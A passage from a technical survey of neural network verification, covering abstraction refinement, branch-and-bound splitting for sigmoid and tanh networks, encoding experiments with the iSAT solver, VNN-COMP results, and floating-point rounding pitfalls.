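| a₁ | 0.622 | 0.599 | 0.024 |
| a₂ | 0.269 | 0.354 | 0.085 |

The second neuron causes almost four-fifths of the error, so it makes sense to halve its box, which covers z₂ from −1 to −0.5. At x = 0.2, z₂ is −0.6, in the upper half, and the narrower box limits y to at most 0.302. But the solver can now return x = 0.1, where z₂ is −0.8. This is in the lower half, where a₂ can still be as low as 0.269 and y as high as 0.354. A single refinement often leaves other spurious counterexamples nearby.

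Verifiers usually look for real violations before they start refining. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this order in α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on CROWN. The verifier first runs an adversarial attack, which changes an input step by step to push the output toward a violation. If the attack fails, the verifier tries linear bounds on the whole problem, and it splits the problem only if those bounds don't prove the property.

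### NeVer: narrowing every box

Pulina and Tacchella automated the refinement loop in NeVer, the tool from their 2010 paper. NeVer checks whether a network's output stays inside a safe interval for all inputs within given ranges. Lindsey Kuper describes the method in a 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*. It has five steps:

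1. Replace each activation with boxes. A single number, p, sets how coarse they are across the whole network.
2. Use HySAT, a predecessor of iSAT, to search for an unsafe output.
3. If there is none, the real network is safe.
4. If there is one, run the real network on the same input. If the real output is also unsafe, the violation is real.
5. If the real output is safe, reduce p and return to the first step.

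A spurious counterexample triggers the refinement but does not affect which boxes shrink, so NeVer also narrows boxes that caused no error. On the running example, a loop that starts with one box per neuron and halves the box width each time would need five rounds to reach the 16 boxes per neuron that prove the property.

NeVer worked only on very small networks. The network in the 2010 case study had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then evaluated the leading SMT solvers on problems of this kind. According to the *Reluplex* paper (2017), Pulina and Tacchella's approach could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, puts the number "in the order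 of tens" and says that the encoding hardly scales to the deep networks then in use. Reluplex had already handled a network with 1,800 ReLUs, although ReLUs are easier to encode than sigmoids.

NeVer also added its spurious counterexamples to the training data and retrained the network, whose outputs then stayed closer to the safe interval. Retraining was practical because the original network took less than a second to train. Kuper doubts that repeated retraining would work for networks that take days.

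Some later methods simplify the network itself by merging neurons, and separate them again when a counterexample is spurious. If this takes many rounds, it can be slower than verifying the original network. Other work uses the counterexample to decide where to refine. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) applies this idea to branch and bound.

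### Splitting the range and recomputing the lines

Branch and bound starts with bounds for the whole problem. If they do not prove the property, it splits a range in two and computes new bounds on each part. It discards every part where the property holds and splits the others again. The search ends when no parts are left, when a test finds a real violation, or when time runs out.

In the running example, the smallest-area lines already prove the 0.32 claim without splitting, but no single pair of lines proves the stricter claim that y never exceeds 0.25. Cutting the range of z₁ into four pieces of width 1 is enough to prove both claims:

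| Piece of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Bound from intervals | Bound from lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | [−3, −2] | 0.222 | 0.158 |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, −1] | 0.381 | 0.243 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| [1, 2] | [0, 1] | 0.381 | 0.243 |

Interval bisection needs nine pieces to prove the 0.32 claim and 55 to prove the 0.25 claim. Lines need fewer pieces because their error shrinks with the square of the piece's width and because they preserve the dependence on the shared input. On the piece [0, 1], the two lines have the same slope, so z₁ cancels and the bound equals the true maximum, tanh(¼), which interval methods cannot prove. The bound is exact here only because the example is symmetric around z₁ = 0.5.

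Splitting does not always tighten the bound immediately. If we cut the range of z₁ in half and apply the smallest-area rule to each half, the bounds are 0.276 and 0.275, slightly worse than the 0.273 for the whole range. The rule minimizes the area for each neuron separately, and here the new lines cancel less well. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the old bound whenever it is better. It can also keep the old slopes and only shift the lines closer to the curve. In *Closing the Loop*, a paper on systems with neural controllers, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) prove for their relaxation that pieces treated this way are never looser than the original.

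### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Splitting an input range narrows the ranges of many neurons at once, but it is impractical when there are hundreds of inputs. Halving each of 784 pixel ranges once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split the pre-activation range of one neuron at a time.

This creates a complication for back-substitution, which ends by maximizing a linear expression over the whole input range. On the upper half of the running example, where z₁ is at least 0, the new lines give

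y ≤ 0.2747 − 0.0391z₁

The right-hand side is at most 0.275 on this half. But a verifier that split the neuron without narrowing the input range would also consider z₁ = −2, where the right-hand side is 0.353. That is too high to prove even the 0.32 claim.

β-CROWN, a 2021 extension of CROWN, solves this by adding a multiple of the split constraint to the bound. Since z₁ ≥ 0 on this half, the following also holds for any β ≥ 0:

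y ≤ 0.2747 − 0.0391z₁ + βz₁

Choosing β = 0.0391 cancels z₁ and brings the bound back to 0.275. In a larger network, every split has its own multiplier, and β-CROWN tunes the multipliers together with the slopes of the lines.

### Where to split

The best point to split a ReLU is always zero. The function is exactly linear on either side, so the verifier no longer needs the triangle relaxation and never has to split that neuron again. A smooth function is not linear on either side of any point, so a verifier may have to split the same neuron several times.

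Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. For the second neuron of the running example, whose pre-activation ranges from −3 to 1, the areas are as follows:

| Split point | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| No split | 0.481 |
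| 0, where the curvature changes | 0.281 |
| −1, the middle | 0.096 |
| About −1.3, the best point | 0.080 |

Splitting at zero is a poor choice here because it leaves the long, strongly curved stretch from −3 to 0 in one piece. The sigmoid is almost straight from −1 to 1, so a piece covering that range does little harm even though it contains zero.

Searching for the best point at every split would take too long, so the GenBaB method searches in advance over a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a table. During verification, it looks up the closest range. Building the table, which is needed only once per network, took between 49 and 112 seconds for networks with sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU activations, and about 12 minutes for more complex architectures.

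### Which neuron to split

A large network has thousands of possible splits, and computing the true effect of each one would take too long. GenBaB estimates the effects with a heuristic called BBPS (bound propagation with shortcuts). The first pass through the network has already produced lines that bound each pre-activation directly in terms of the inputs. To score a split, BBPS updates the lines of the neuron being split, propagates the output bound back to that neuron, and then uses the stored lines to express the bound directly in terms of the inputs. BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, stops earlier and ignores some of the remaining terms, so its estimates are less precise.

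Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on classifiers for small color photographs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255 and each query to run for 300 seconds. They left out images that plain CROWN could verify and images for which an attack succeeded, so the results cover only the harder cases. The results below are the number of images, out of 100, that each version verified on networks with four layers of 100 neurons.

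| Activation | Tuned lines, no splitting | BaBSR, split in the middle | BBPS, split in the middle | BBPS, optimized points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

For sigmoid, tanh and sine, most of the improvement came from choosing better neurons to split, and the split point mattered little. The split point mattered more for GELU. Gains were usually smaller on larger networks. With 500 sigmoid neurons per layer, for example, the number of verified images rose only from 16 to 24.

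Splitting also helps little if the initial bounds are very loose. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, GenBaB verified 62 of 100 images, the same number as without splitting, although attacks had found counterexamples for only eight. Splitting did not improve the result on a tanh network either. Shi and colleagues suggest that the starting bounds were too loose, possibly because these networks had not been trained for robustness.

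GenBaB can also split the inputs of products, quotients and other operations, which occur in transformers. On one small vision transformer, splitting raised the number of verified images from 1 to 49, out of 67 that attacks had not ruled out. Most of the gain came from splitting the network's ReLUs, which alone verified 47. Another test used a network that plans the output of power plants, and the property to verify contained sines and products from the physics of the grid. One of the 23 queries had a real counterexample. GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting.

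### When splitting is certain to finish

For ReLU networks, branch and bound makes an incomplete method complete. In the worst case, it splits the problem until each part contains a single activation pattern, which a linear program can check exactly. The verifier needs this exact check because rough bounds could leave the last parts undecided. In practice, it usually decides most branches long before splitting every neuron.

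For smooth activations, the lines never match the curve exactly, but the error converges to zero. As with intervals, this is enough to prove any property that holds with some margin, but the search may never end if the maximum exactly equals the limit. If the output exceeds the limit at some input, it also does so at all inputs sufficiently close to that one, because the network is continuous. Testing one input from every piece of the input range will therefore eventually find a violation if one exists.

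Such completeness guarantees assume unlimited time and exact arithmetic. With a five-minute limit, a verifier that is complete for ReLU networks but not for sigmoid networks can still fail on a ReLU network and succeed on a sigmoid one.

### What single-neuron relaxations cannot prove

Choosing better lines for each neuron helps only up to a point. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) described all the LP-based verifiers they knew of as special cases of one framework. Computing the best bounds the framework allows for ReLU networks took more than 22 years of processor time, and these bounds were not much better than those of existing fast methods. A large gap remained between what the verifiers could prove and what attacks could disprove.

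The ReLU version of the running example, with a₁ = ReLU(2x) and a₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), shows what is missing. The triangles only put z₃ = a₁ − a₂ in [−0.5, 1.5]. Two facts about the pair give the exact range:

- a₂ ≤ a₁, because 2x − 1 is always less than 2x and ReLU never decreases.
- a₁ − a₂ ≤ 1, because the two inputs differ by 1 and ReLU never rises faster than its input.

Adding these constraints to the linear program narrows the range of z₃ to [0, 1], so the verifier does not have to split the third neuron.

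The limit applies to relaxations that describe a ReLU's output in terms of its pre-activation alone, so joint constraints are not the only way around it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses tighter inequalities that involve a neuron's individual inputs, much like the cuts that Anderson and colleagues added to big-M. One of its algorithms is fast and beats the best result possible with triangles. These inequalities would not help in the example above, where each of the first two neurons has only one input.

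### Constraints on a few neurons at a time

The main problem with joint constraints is how many there are. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* bounds sums and differences of the neurons in a group. A group of d neurons has 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 such combinations, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Bounding every combination for every group in a large network takes a great deal of computation.

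The method therefore picks only two or three neurons, all from the same layer. It selects them with a variant of BBPS, on the grounds that a neuron worth splitting also has bounding lines that are too loose. To bound a combination of two ReLUs, it computes a bound for each of the four combinations of active and inactive neurons and keeps the loosest. It then solves a series of linear programs with the joint constraints to tighten the bounds on other neurons.

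The paper illustrates this with a small network whose output must not be negative. Bounding each neuron separately with lines gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, which narrowly fails to prove this. Eight joint constraints on two neurons raise the bound to 0.1, which is enough for the proof. Adding constraints for another pair does not improve the bound.

The experiments compared three versions of Marabou on 344 robustness queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours per query. The versions differed only in how they computed the bounds at the start of the search.

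| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron lines (DeepPoly) | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints on two or three neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The average times are hard to compare because each covers a different set of queries, but the version with the most constraints clearly spent too long on its initial bounds. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, it solved none of the 100 queries, while the partial version solved 98 and DeepPoly 33. It did best on one network that combined ReLU, multiplication and softmax, where it solved all 36 queries and the partial version solved 29. However, it took an average of 6,485 seconds per query on that network, while the partial version averaged 54 seconds on the queries it solved.

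DeepPoly uses fixed rules for its lines, which makes it a fairly weak baseline. Shi and colleagues give a broader comparison on a digit classifier with six layers of 100 sigmoid neurons. DeepPoly verified 30 of 100 images, and PRIMA, a method with joint constraints, verified 53. Tuned single-neuron lines verified 62 without splitting, and GenBaB verified 71. Tuning and splitting helped more than joint constraints on that network, so the partial method might gain less in a verifier that already tunes its lines.

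### Fewer pieces or cheaper pieces

The total running time is roughly the number of pieces multiplied by the time per piece. Each additional level of splitting can double the number of pieces, so a tighter bound that removes k levels can reduce that number by a factor of up to 2ᵏ. For example, a bound that takes 100 times as long to compute can still reduce the total time if it removes seven levels, since 2⁷ is 128. If the faster bound would have needed only three or four levels, the tighter one takes longer overall. Graphics processors make fast, loose bounds more competitive because they can process many pieces at once.

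A verifier can also spend the extra time on choosing better splits. α,β-CROWN's standard heuristic for ReLU networks, called FSB, shortlists splits with BaBSR, tries each one and measures how much the bounds improve. Davis and colleagues extended this to two successive splits, so that the choice also takes into account how much a following split could improve the bounds. They use this "lookahead" only for the first five levels or rounds of splitting, because a bad choice near the top of the search creates extra work in every branch below it.

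One score for choosing splits in Marabou favors balanced ones. The score is ab/(a + b + 1), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of other neurons whose states the split fixes on each side. Fixing five neurons on each side scores 2.3, but fixing nine on one side and one on the other scores only 0.8. The second split would leave the side with one fixed neuron almost as hard as the original problem.

With BaBSR as the underlying heuristic, lookahead increased the number of queries Marabou solved from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark with unusually large input regions. On four sets of 500 queries about digit classifiers, the change ranged from one fewer query solved to nine more. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved only two additional queries, but queries that required splitting finished 15% to 24% faster on average. In Marabou, lookahead increased the time for an easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds,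 almost all of it spent on lookahead. It reduced the time for a hard query from 538 to 66 seconds, including seven seconds of lookahead.

Verifiers can also save work by reusing results from earlier queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores each combination of ReLU states found to be impossible and rules it out immediately in later queries about the same network. This made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on tasks with many related queries, such as finding the largest pixel change a classifier can tolerate. A stored combination remains valid only if the new query's input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones. Results for a large pixel change therefore carry over to a smaller one, but not the other way around.

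## Measuring what an encoding costs

Few experiments isolate how the encoding of a smooth activation affects the computation needed for verification, because most papers compare whole verifiers that differ in many other ways. In the most direct test, Grundt and colleagues gave the solver iSAT the same networks and queries with the sigmoid encoded in three ways. The two exact encodings both beat the third, which approximated the sigmoid with boxes. This result is compatible with the fact that competition-winning verifiers all approximate smooth activations, because those verifiers use a different kind of approximation and a different kind of search.

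### The braking test

Grundt and colleagues trained 16 networks to decide whether a train must brake for a stationary train ahead. The inputs are the train's speed, its position and the position of the other train, and the outputs are a vote for braking and a vote against. The networks have two to five hidden layers with 12, 25, 50 or 100 sigmoid neurons each, so the smallest has 24 hidden neurons and the largest 500. The training examples came from a formula. A train moving at v meters per second needs v²/1.4 meters to stop at its maximum deceleration of 0.7 m/s², and it has to stop at least 400 meters short of the other train.

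Every query asked iSAT for an input at which the network votes against braking. Four scenarios restricted the inputs in different ways:

| Scenario | Allowed inputs |
|---|---|
| A | No restriction |
| B | The other train is ahead |
| C | Speed above 25 m/s, trains at 15,000 m and 35,000 m |
| D | Speed above 25 m/s, both trains below 800 m |

In scenario C, the trains are 20 kilometers apart, and a train at top speed can stop within five. A well-trained network votes against braking there, so iSAT should find a solution. Scenarios A and B include the same inputs, so they should have solutions too. In scenario D, the train needs 446 meters to stop at 25 m/s but has less than 400 meters before it reaches the safety margin. A vote against braking is always wrong there, so only this scenario calls for a proof. The other three mainly measure how fast iSAT finds solutions, not how fast it proves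 that none exist.

The compositional encoding built the sigmoid from multiplication and the exponential function, while the dedicated propagator handled the sigmoid in one step. The approximating encoding used boxes of width 0.5 for pre-activations between −8 and 8, plus an unbounded box at each end. That makes 34 implications per neuron, one for each box, or 17,000 for the largest network. With 16 networks and four scenarios, each encoding had 64 runs of up to four hours each.

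| | Dedicated | Compositional | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| Runs that timed out | 28 | 32 | 38 |
| Total time | 4.87 days | 5.74 days | 7.14 days |
| Share of total time spent on timeouts | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| Average time per finished run | 8 min | 18 min | 45 min |

The last two rows follow from the others, since each timeout counts as four hours. They show that the total times mostly reflect the number of timeouts. With an eight-hour limit, all three totals could be much larger, and the gaps between them could widen or narrow. The averages in the last row differ more, but each covers a different set of runs.

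The dedicated propagator did at least as well as the compositional encoding throughout, and its advantage was clearest on long runs. Boxes often took about ten times as long as the dedicated propagator, or longer, but were much faster on some runs. One possible reason is that a loose encoding has extra solutions, and the solver may find one early.

A finished run does not always settle the query, because iSAT may stop with only a candidate solution. In scenario D, both exact encodings proved the property for two networks, which had two layers of 25 and 50 neurons. Boxes proved it for none of the 16 networks; on those two, one run ended in a candidate solution and the other timed out.

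### Long sums and harder queries

The first tests also revealed a problem unrelated to sigmoids. Before searching, iSAT converts the formula into its own internal form, and the time this took grew exponentially with the number of terms in a sum because of how iSAT nested additions. In the worst case, a sum of four terms becomes ((a + b) + c) + d, and each further term adds a level of nesting. A neuron that reads 784 pixels would then need 783 levels. Grouping the terms in pairs, as in (a + b) + (c + d), reduces this to ten.

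After Grundt and colleagues changed iSAT to balance its sums in this way, it also solved test problems faster, although the solving time still appeared to grow exponentially. They did not establish why it was faster, but a likely reason is that a new bound on one term now passes through far fewer partial sums before it affects the total. With more than 4,096 terms, both versions ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes.

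Using the improved solver, they compared the two exact encodings on harder queries, where success usually means a proof. They left out boxes because boxes had done poorly in the first results. One test used the 16 braking networks and required a vote for braking whenever the train was within the 400-meter margin. The dedicated propagator finished eight queries and proved the property in six. The compositional encoding finished four and proved two, both of which the dedicated propagator also proved.

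The other test used two digit classifiers with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and each of the 360 queries tested whether one particular wrong digit could score at least as high as the right one. The dedicated propagator produced 119 proofs and the compositional encoding produced 118. All the other queries timed out. An image counts as verified only if all nine of its queries succeed, so 119 proofs could verify at most 13 of the 40 image-network pairs.

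The structure of the networks may explain the tie. The digit classifiers have more than 650 weights for every sigmoid, whereas the braking networks have at most 81. In the digit classifiers, iSAT probably spends most of its time on the weighted sums, so a faster sigmoid makes little difference. Grundt and colleagues did not test this. They also considered that the compositional encoding's auxiliary variables might sometimes help by giving the solver more places to split.

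The number of neurons did not predict difficulty well. The dedicated propagator proved the braking property for a network with four layers of 50 neurons but not for one with three such layers. On the digit task, proofs were about equally common for both classifiers, even though one was twice the size of the other. The input ranges may matter more. The digit queries allow only tiny changes to each pixel, while the braking queries cover speeds from 20 to 80 m/s and many positions along the track.

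Researchers using the same family of solvers had earlier struggled with much smaller networks. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues checked a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. According to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, that problem was already challenging with 26 neurons, even with their extensions to iSAT3, a later version of the solver. The sizes are not directly comparable, however, because their queries also included the nonlinear motion of the cart and pole.

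Grundt and colleagues recommend writing a dedicated propagator only for activations that occur often enough to justify the effort. Their results support this, since the propagator doubled the number of finished queries on one task and made almost no difference on the other.

### Why the boxes lost

The boxes were fixed, while both exact encodings adapt to the range the solver has reached. If iSAT has narrowed a pre-activation to between 0.1 and 0.3, an exact encoding limits the sigmoid to between 0.525 and 0.574. The fixed box from 0 to 0.5 still allows anything from 0.5 to 0.622, and splitting the range further never tightens it. Boxes of this width were already too loose for the running example, and in a layer of 100 neurons, many more of these errors can add up.

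Grundt and colleagues used a single box width throughout, whereas a refinement loop like NeVer's would have narrowed the boxes after a spurious counterexample. Their result is therefore little evidence of how well boxes work with refinement. Refinement could fix the looseness, but narrower boxes mean more implications, so each run would not necessarily be faster.

Grundt and colleagues suspect that the implications caused the slowness by making the logical part of the problem much more complex, but they left this for future work. The form of the implications suggests a more specific explanation. Each one has the form "if z lies in this box, then a lies in that range", so it bounds a only once the solver has narrowed z to a single box. In the running example, z₁ starts between −2 and 2, which spans eight boxes. None of the implications applies yet, so a₁ is bounded only between 0 and 1, whereas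 an exact encoding immediately gives a range from 0.119 to 0.881.

The same boxes could be written as one-sided implications, such as "if z < 0.5, then a ≤ 0.622" and "if z ≥ 0, then a ≥ 0.5". These allow essentially the same solutions but give useful bounds even while z spans several boxes. Running both versions would show how much of the slowdown comes from how the boxes are written. A second experiment could replace the implications with a dedicated propagator that returns the bounds of the fixed boxes in one step. This would keep the imprecision, so any remaining disadvantage would come from that.

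The choice of solver also favored the exact encodings. iSAT has a built-in exponential function, so bounding a sigmoid takes only a few interval operations, and an approximation can save little time. A linear solver cannot represent the sigmoid exactly, so it needs an approximation to handle the network. The test therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, in an interval solver with a native exponential, exact encodings work better than fixed boxes of moderate width.

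### Eight verifiers on sigmoid and tanh networks

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images each. In the main test, each pixel could change by up to 0.012, and each query had a one-hour limit. The verifiers ran with their default settings because most users would not know how to tune them. The comparison took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

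Four of the verifiers could handle sigmoid networks, and three of those could also handle tanh. The table shows how many of the 600 queries in each category they solved. MN-BaB combines linear bounds, joint constraints on several neurons, and branch and bound.

| Verifier | Hardware | Sigmoid, digits | Sigmoid, photos | Tanh, digits | Tanh, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | One processor core | 581 | 0 | 556 | 0 |
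| Marabou | One processor core | 0 | 0 | not supported | not supported |
| α,β-CROWN | Graphics processor | 306 | 538 | 319 | 497 |
| MN-BaB | Graphics processor | 305 | 338 | 0 | 0 |

All three verifiers that solved any of these queries use linear bounds. Marabou, whose method comes closest to that of a general SMT solver, solved none. This fits the competition results. However, MN-BaB's zeros for tanh came from software errors, so they don't measure the quality of its bounds. König found that errors and unsupported network structures were common, even though all the networks were in a standard file format.

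The counts also combine proofs and counterexamples. On the tanh networks that classify photographs, α,β-CROWN's 497 solved queries consist of 494 counterexamples and three proofs, so someone who wants proofs would learn little from comparing 497 with 556. For digits, 544 of VeriNet's 581 solved sigmoid queries are proofs.

A graphics processor usually works on one query at a time, while a machine with 32 cores can run 32 single-core queries at once. König therefore also compared the verifiers at equal cost. Cloud prices were $2.176 an hour for the verifiers on graphics processors and $0.0464 for the others, so König gave the former a time limit 46.9 times shorter, or about 77 seconds. They were still the most cost-efficient in many cases, but on the tanh networks VeriNet solved a large share of the queries on which α,β-CROWN failed.

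Rankings can also hide that verifiers solve different queries. On ReLU networks for photographs, Neurify, another verifier based on linear bounds, solved 915 of 2,500 queries and VeriNet solved 841. Running both on every query, each for half the time, would have solved 963.

### The annual competition

Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run verifiers on common sets of queries, using hardware of equal price. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organizers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Tools must finish before the time limit, but finishing sooner earns no extra points. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition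 (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track. A new tool, Vibecheck, was close behind with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, as in the year before.

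Several benchmarks contain sigmoids, always alongside ReLUs or other functions. The table below includes three of them. dist_shift checks a digit classifier on images that a second network has distorted. nn4sys covers networks used in databases and video-streaming systems. ml4acopf concerns predictions for power grids and also includes sines, cosines and squares. The table gives the number of proofs, excluding counterexamples.

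| Tool | Main method | dist_shift (72 queries) | nn4sys (194) | ml4acopf (69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Tuned lines with splitting | 64 | 194 | 62 |
| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds with splitting | 64 | 184 | 60 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 64 | 163 | 34 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with approximate bounds | 64 | 121 | 45 |
| SuperSimple | Tuned lines without splitting | 53 | 26 | 17 |
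| Agate | Intervals with input splitting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PyRAT uses zonotopes, which are sets that record how errors in different neurons depend on each other, so they can preserve some of the cancellation that intervals lose. NeuralSAT learns from failed cases, much as an SMT solver does, but uses approximate bounds to detect them. Its fourth place shows that logical search and approximation can work well together. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University built SuperSimple as a deliberately basic baseline.

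Agate's search is the closest to iSAT's, since it also bounds values with intervals and splits input ranges, though it runs on a graphics processor and has no logical search of iSAT's kind. Across the main track, it produced 254 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Agate was an early version, so some of the gap may come from missing features. Agate's results were better on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, where it proved 85 of the 139 properties that hold.

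The tools differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of any one method. SuperSimple, for example, ran on CPUs, while the others in the table ran on GPUs. Teams can also tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance. Most importantly, no solver with an exact encoding of the sigmoid took part, so the results don't show whether one would have done better.

Vibecheck's developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the program over two months. If AI can write a verifier that nearly wins the competition, writing a dedicated propagator for a new activation may now take much less human work than it did for Grundt and colleagues in 2022.

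### Why linear bounds do better than boxes

In the running example, encoding each neuron's activation with one pair of lines was enough to prove the property, but encoding it with eight boxes was not. The lines also added no cases to the search.

Competition tools recompute their lines whenever they split the problem, so the approximation tightens as the search goes on. In this respect they resemble iSAT's exact encodings more than its fixed boxes, because an exact encoding also gives iSAT only an interval for each activation, which iSAT recalculates every time the input range shrinks. For proofs, being able to tighten the approximation during the search seems to matter more than whether the original constraint was exact.

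Replacing the boxes with lines in iSAT would probably not help much. Interval propagation handles one constraint at a time, so the slopes of different neurons' lines would never cancel. On its own, a line can bound a neuron's output more loosely than the exact encoding does. Choosing an encoding therefore also means choosing an algorithm that can exploit it.

Linear-bound verifiers also benefit from graphics processors, whereas iSAT explores one part of the search space at a time. Comparing iSAT's exact encodings directly with a modern linear-bound verifier on the same sigmoid networks would help separate the effects of hardware from those of the bounds. Grundt and colleagues called such a comparison indispensable but left it for future work.

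### Running a fair comparison

Measuring the cost of an encoding requires changing only the encoding and keeping the solver version, networks, input ranges, hardware and time limit the same. The solver version matters because changes unrelated to activations can also affect preparation and solving, as balanced sums did in iSAT. Approximations should also be tested at several levels of precision, because results from a single box width cannot show whether boxes are slow in general or only at that width.

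Proofs and counterexamples need separate counts because finding one violation is often much easier than ruling out all of them. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. On one set of image classifiers, it found 33 counterexamples and no proofs. That benchmark excluded images that plain CROWN could verify, which makes the contrast sharper than usual. For interval solvers, candidate solutions should be counted as a third category because they don't settle whether the property holds.

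Adversarial attacks should be switched off, because they run the network directly without using the encoding and can distort the result. On a competition benchmark of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, SuperSimple's attack found all 662 counterexamples, but its bounds proved only 161 of the 418 properties that held. It solved 76% of the queries overall but only 39% of those that needed a proof. Another option is to keep the attack but run the same one once for every encoding, and remove the queries it solves.

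An "unsatisfiable" answer should count as a proof only if the method that produced it is sound. The competition, however, accepts such an answer unless someone produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which estimates a network's output range from samples, received credit for 204 "unsatisfiable" answers, although its developer describes them as unsound.

Timeouts and software errors should be reported separately, not hidden in an average. One clear way to present running times is to plot how many queries each encoding has solved after one minute, ten minutes, an hour and so on, as Grundt and colleagues did for their harder queries. Average times are comparable only for queries that every encoding finished, which tend to be the easy ones, so the number of unfinished queries should appear next to the average.

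Preparation time should be measured too. VNN-COMP measures each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjusts the time limits accordingly. In 2026, start-up took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds, a large difference when some queries have a 20-second limit. But measurements on tiny networks don't capture preparation time that grows with network size, as iSAT's preprocessing time did. That time has to be measured on the networks in the test and reported separately from solving time, so that readers who plan to run many queries on one network can divide it among them.

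## Checking that the verdict holds for the real network

An exact encoding describes a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed program rounds almost every result to a fixed number of binary digits, and so does the solver, often in a different way. A verdict can therefore be wrong because of rounding errors in the solver, or because the encoding differs slightly from the deployed program.

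### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, this format can represent only even numbers. A program that adds 2²⁴, then 1, then −2²⁴ loses the 1 in the first addition and returns 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, it returns the correct answer, 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1, but the same error occurs with 2⁵³ in place of 2²⁴.

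A neuron's pre-activation is a long sum, and the order of its terms depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can change between runs. The file formats researchers use to exchange networks do not specify the order either.

Rounding also affects activation functions. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), is a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation and never decreases over the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A propagator that evaluates the function only at the ends of an interval relies on the function being monotonic, so its bounds have to allow for these decreases.

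Counterexamples can disappear as well. The same paper translated 208 competition queries with known counterexamples into C code. For two of them, none of the known counterexamples still violated the property when the C program ran.

### A binary variable that is almost zero

MILP solvers accept small violations of their constraints. By default, Gurobi treats a variable as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of one. In the big-M encoding, the inequality a ≤ u·d forces an inactive neuron's output to zero only if d is exactly zero. Suppose that z is −0.5, so the true output is 0, and that the solver settles on d = 0.00001:

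| Bounds on z | Largest output the solver accepts |
|---|---|
| [−1, 2] | 0.00002 |
| [−100, 200] | 0.002 |
| [−10,000, 20,000] | 0.2 |

With the loosest bounds, a neuron that should be switched off can output 0.2, and the next layer may multiply that by a large weight. Tight bounds on the pre-activations therefore make the answer more reliable, and they also speed up the search.

This kind of slack adds solutions, so it leads to spurious counterexamples, which can be exposed by running the real network. False proofs are more dangerous because no such test exists for them. They can arise if the solver rounds a bound in the wrong direction and discards a region that contains a violation, or if someone misreads the output. A MILP solver that maximizes y usually stops once its best solution is close enough to its proved upper bound, and only the upper bound supports a proof.

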